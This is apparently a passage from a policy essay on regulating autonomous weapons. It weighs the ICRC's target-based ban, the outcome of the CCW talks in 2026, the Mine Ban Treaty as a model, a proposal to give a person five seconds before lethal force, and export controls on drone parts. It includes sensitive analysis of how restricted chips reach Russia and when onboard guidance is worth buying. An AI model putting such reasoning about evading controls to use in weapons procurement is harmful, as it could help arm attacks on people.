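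A neutral rule can still affect learned software more than other software. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person being involved, "including through real-time machine learning". This would hardly affect the Harpy or a Ukrainian guidance module, but it could be a serious problem for Scout AI, which advertises that its system adjusts the plan as the situation changes.

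Separate rules would probably work best alongside a neutral definition. They address a weakness of learned software and cover decision-support systems, but on their own they would exempt the mines and air-defence systems that have killed people by mistake. Officials who think current policy is enough would oppose them, as would campaigners who want a ban whether or not a weapon uses AI. Governments would also have to trust the test results that other governments report.

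### The Red Cross position: what a weapon may attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that depend mainly on the target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

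The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Civilians would be at risk, and so would wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would get them.

The limit on which objects the weapon may attack makes it much more likely that the commander's judgement at launch will still be correct when the weapon strikes. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying only civilians again by the time a drone arrives. A tank doesn't switch between military and civilian use like this.

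These rules clearly allow or prohibit most of the cases. An army could keep the Harpy and use the Patriot's automatic mode against missiles. It could send a drone to hunt for tanks, but not for infantry or minivans. The propane tanks at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia were not military by nature, so the Russian drone would have been illegal no matter how accurately it recognised them.

An army that wants its drones to hunt infantry by themselves would have to give that up. It might also question why software may attack a tank with a crew inside but not the same soldiers on foot. The ICRC would presumably answer that a tank is much easier to tell from a civilian object, although a crew trying to surrender would still be in danger.

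An inspector could check whether narrow software has "person" or "minivan" on the list of targets its detector recognises, although retraining could change that list the next day. A weapon that accepts any description has no such list to inspect. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, so an order to find a man in a blue jacket would break it, but investigators would need a record of that order as well as a copy of the software. A language model therefore makes this kind of rule harder to verify, even though the rule doesn't mention language models.

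### What the UN talks decided in 2026

The final report of September 2026 was weaker than the ICRC wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

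The group asked the CCW's review conference in November to endorse its text and decide what to do next, but it did not recommend a treaty. Governments had very different aims for that decision.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol, with a draft ready in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | Negotiations on a draft protocol, to be ready by 2028 |
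| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Further discussion, with no new restrictions |
| Türkiye | No steps towards a binding treaty |
| China | A mandate that every member could accept |

The seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations, while Schialer proposed 15 days in each of two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

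On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Jurist reports that members will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so even if the group drafts a ban, it could end up voluntary.

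Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia, Jurist names Russia and the United States, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state willing to object could have blocked a stronger result.

Support for a treaty is much broader than this outcome suggests. By September, 70 of the 128 members (55%) wanted to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. During the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But voting for a resolution commits a country to little, and most of those countries don't make the weapons a treaty would restrict.

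### The Mine Ban Treaty as a model

Campaigners against landmines faced the same consensus rule in the 1990s. Parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them, so Canada and other governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW in little more than a year. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same route, though Russia has already called it counterproductive.

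The Mine Ban Treaty regulates mines by their effect. It covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill, whether the trigger is a spring, a wire or an electronic sensor. The treaty does not ban the same explosive if a soldier sets it off by remote control, because a person then chooses when it explodes.

The ICRC borrows this wording almost exactly. Its proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also improves on the treaty by covering how an army uses a weapon as well as what the weapon is designed for. The treaty's definition depends on design, which allows arguments about anti-vehicle mines that a person can also set off.

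The comparison with landmines is weakest on verification. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report their stockpiles, destroy them within four years and clear their minefields. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. A government that gave up autonomous attacks on people could keep all its drones and change only their software, which is easier to reverse than destroying mines. Other countries would have trouble confirming the change, or noticing if the government reversed it in a war.

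Inspectors could still look for evidence after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require weapons to record who chose each target. Those records would be most useful to a government that wanted to investigate itself. An enemy would rarely recover an intact drone, and the next one recovered may well have encrypted software.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, since countries are most likely to leave when they expect to need the weapon. Still, the Mine Ban Treaty made mines disreputable and ended most of the legal trade in them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same, though drones have many more uses than mines and armies would find them harder to give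 up.

### Five seconds for a person to decide

The US Congress could require a human role by law instead of leaving it to a directive. ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a particular mission, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately. Fully autonomous attacks would then be exceptions that somebody had to justify.

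The five-second rule is easy to check for a weapon that keeps a log, because the log can show when the operator received the request and when the weapon fired. But the delay doesn't show how carefully the operator considered the request. The officers who reviewed Lavender's targets reportedly spent 20 seconds on each one and still checked very little. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. ARI presents the five seconds only as a minimum, but a legal minimum can become the usual practice.

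A jammed drone cannot receive human permission, whether the law allows five seconds or five minutes for it. ARI calls jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, but also says mistakes are most dangerous there because nobody can recall the weapon. Commanders would probably want waivers for these missions. If every unit near the front received one, the law would have little effect on drones like those in Ukraine.

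ARI's other proposal might do more, because it applies before the Pentagon signs a contract. A company would have to show that its AI system is robust and that people can oversee it. It would also have to describe the system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses in a standard document. The maker of a tank detector could test it in snow, fog and against decoys, and report the results. Scout AI would find this harder, because its customers can give its system orders that nobody has tested, but the document could at least state which kinds of order the company had tried.

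Both proposals would bind only the United States. The Pentagon is unlikely to welcome them, given that Defense Secretary Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". ARI argues that delay will make the rules harder to introduce, because weapons already in service gain supporters and military plans come to rely on them.

### Controls on parts and small computers

Governments can also restrict the parts that an autonomous weapon needs, which avoids arguments about definitions. The UN talks have left such restrictions almost entirely to national governments. An earlier draft asked states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records his reasons. Some delegations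 thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers divert such weapons to others.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted exports of electronics to Russia. They share a list of 50 product categories that Russia needs for its weapons, including ordinary chips. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, has required export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment since 2023. It also forbids companies from exporting civilian drones that they know are for military use. Both Russia and Ukraine still build drones with many Chinese parts.

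The better-known American controls on advanced AI chips are poorly suited to drones. Under the version published in 2023, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The main threshold is 4,800, and chips that score below 1,600 are not covered. One of Nvidia's small computers for robots performs at most 67 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 536. Regulators designed the controls for data-centre chips, so the controls don't cover onboard computers, for much the same reason that compute thresholds don't cover small networks.

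A lower threshold would soon cover everyday products. Some recent phones perform about half as many operations a second as that small computer. Companies also put such computers in farm machines, warehouse robots and inspection drones, and universities use them for teaching. Requiring a licence for every sale would burden these customers, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect controls on AI hardware to spread to software and algorithms, and fear that governments will also restrict what researchers publish and where they travel.

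Plenty of evidence shows that restricted parts still reach Russia. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found Nvidia computers in the drones, although Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022. The British think tank RUSI examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems that year and identified at least 450 foreign components, most of them from American companies. A foreign part in a wreck does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because Russia may have bought it before the rules took effect. Earlier purchases explain much of what RUSI found in 2022, but that explanation is less likely with each year of the war.

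Export controls that smugglers evade can still raise prices, but prices may have to rise a lot before an army stops buying. At the hit rates reported from Ukraine, adding onboard guidance to a $500 drone is worth up to $2,000 to an average crew. If smuggling raised the price of a $300 guidance computer to $1,500, the army would still save money by buying it. For a skilled crew that already hits 40% of the time, guidance on the same drone is worth only about $440, so the computer would not be worth buying at $1,500. Both results depend on uncertain hit rates, and an army short of pilots might pay more in either case.

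The supply of parts matters as well as their price. A developer who can get 50 computers through resellers may not be able to get 50,000 without attracting attention. Controls on parts may therefore do most to limit large numbers of drones, which a mass attack requires. Customs officers can look for unusual orders, and manufacturers can use serial numbers from wrecks to find out who sold a part. Rules about software don't give investigators physical evidence to trace.

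Governments could also control parts other than small computers. MonoRace's control network ran on the drone's ordinary flight controller, so a shortage of AI computers would affect a weapon's ability to recognise targets more than its ability to fly. Military explosives and fuses have far fewer civilian users than computers, and most governments already license them. Stricter checks on explosives and fuses would burden the public less and would apply to a weapon whatever software it used. These checks would do little against a state that makes its own explosives, but could seriously hinder a small group whose software came from a language model.
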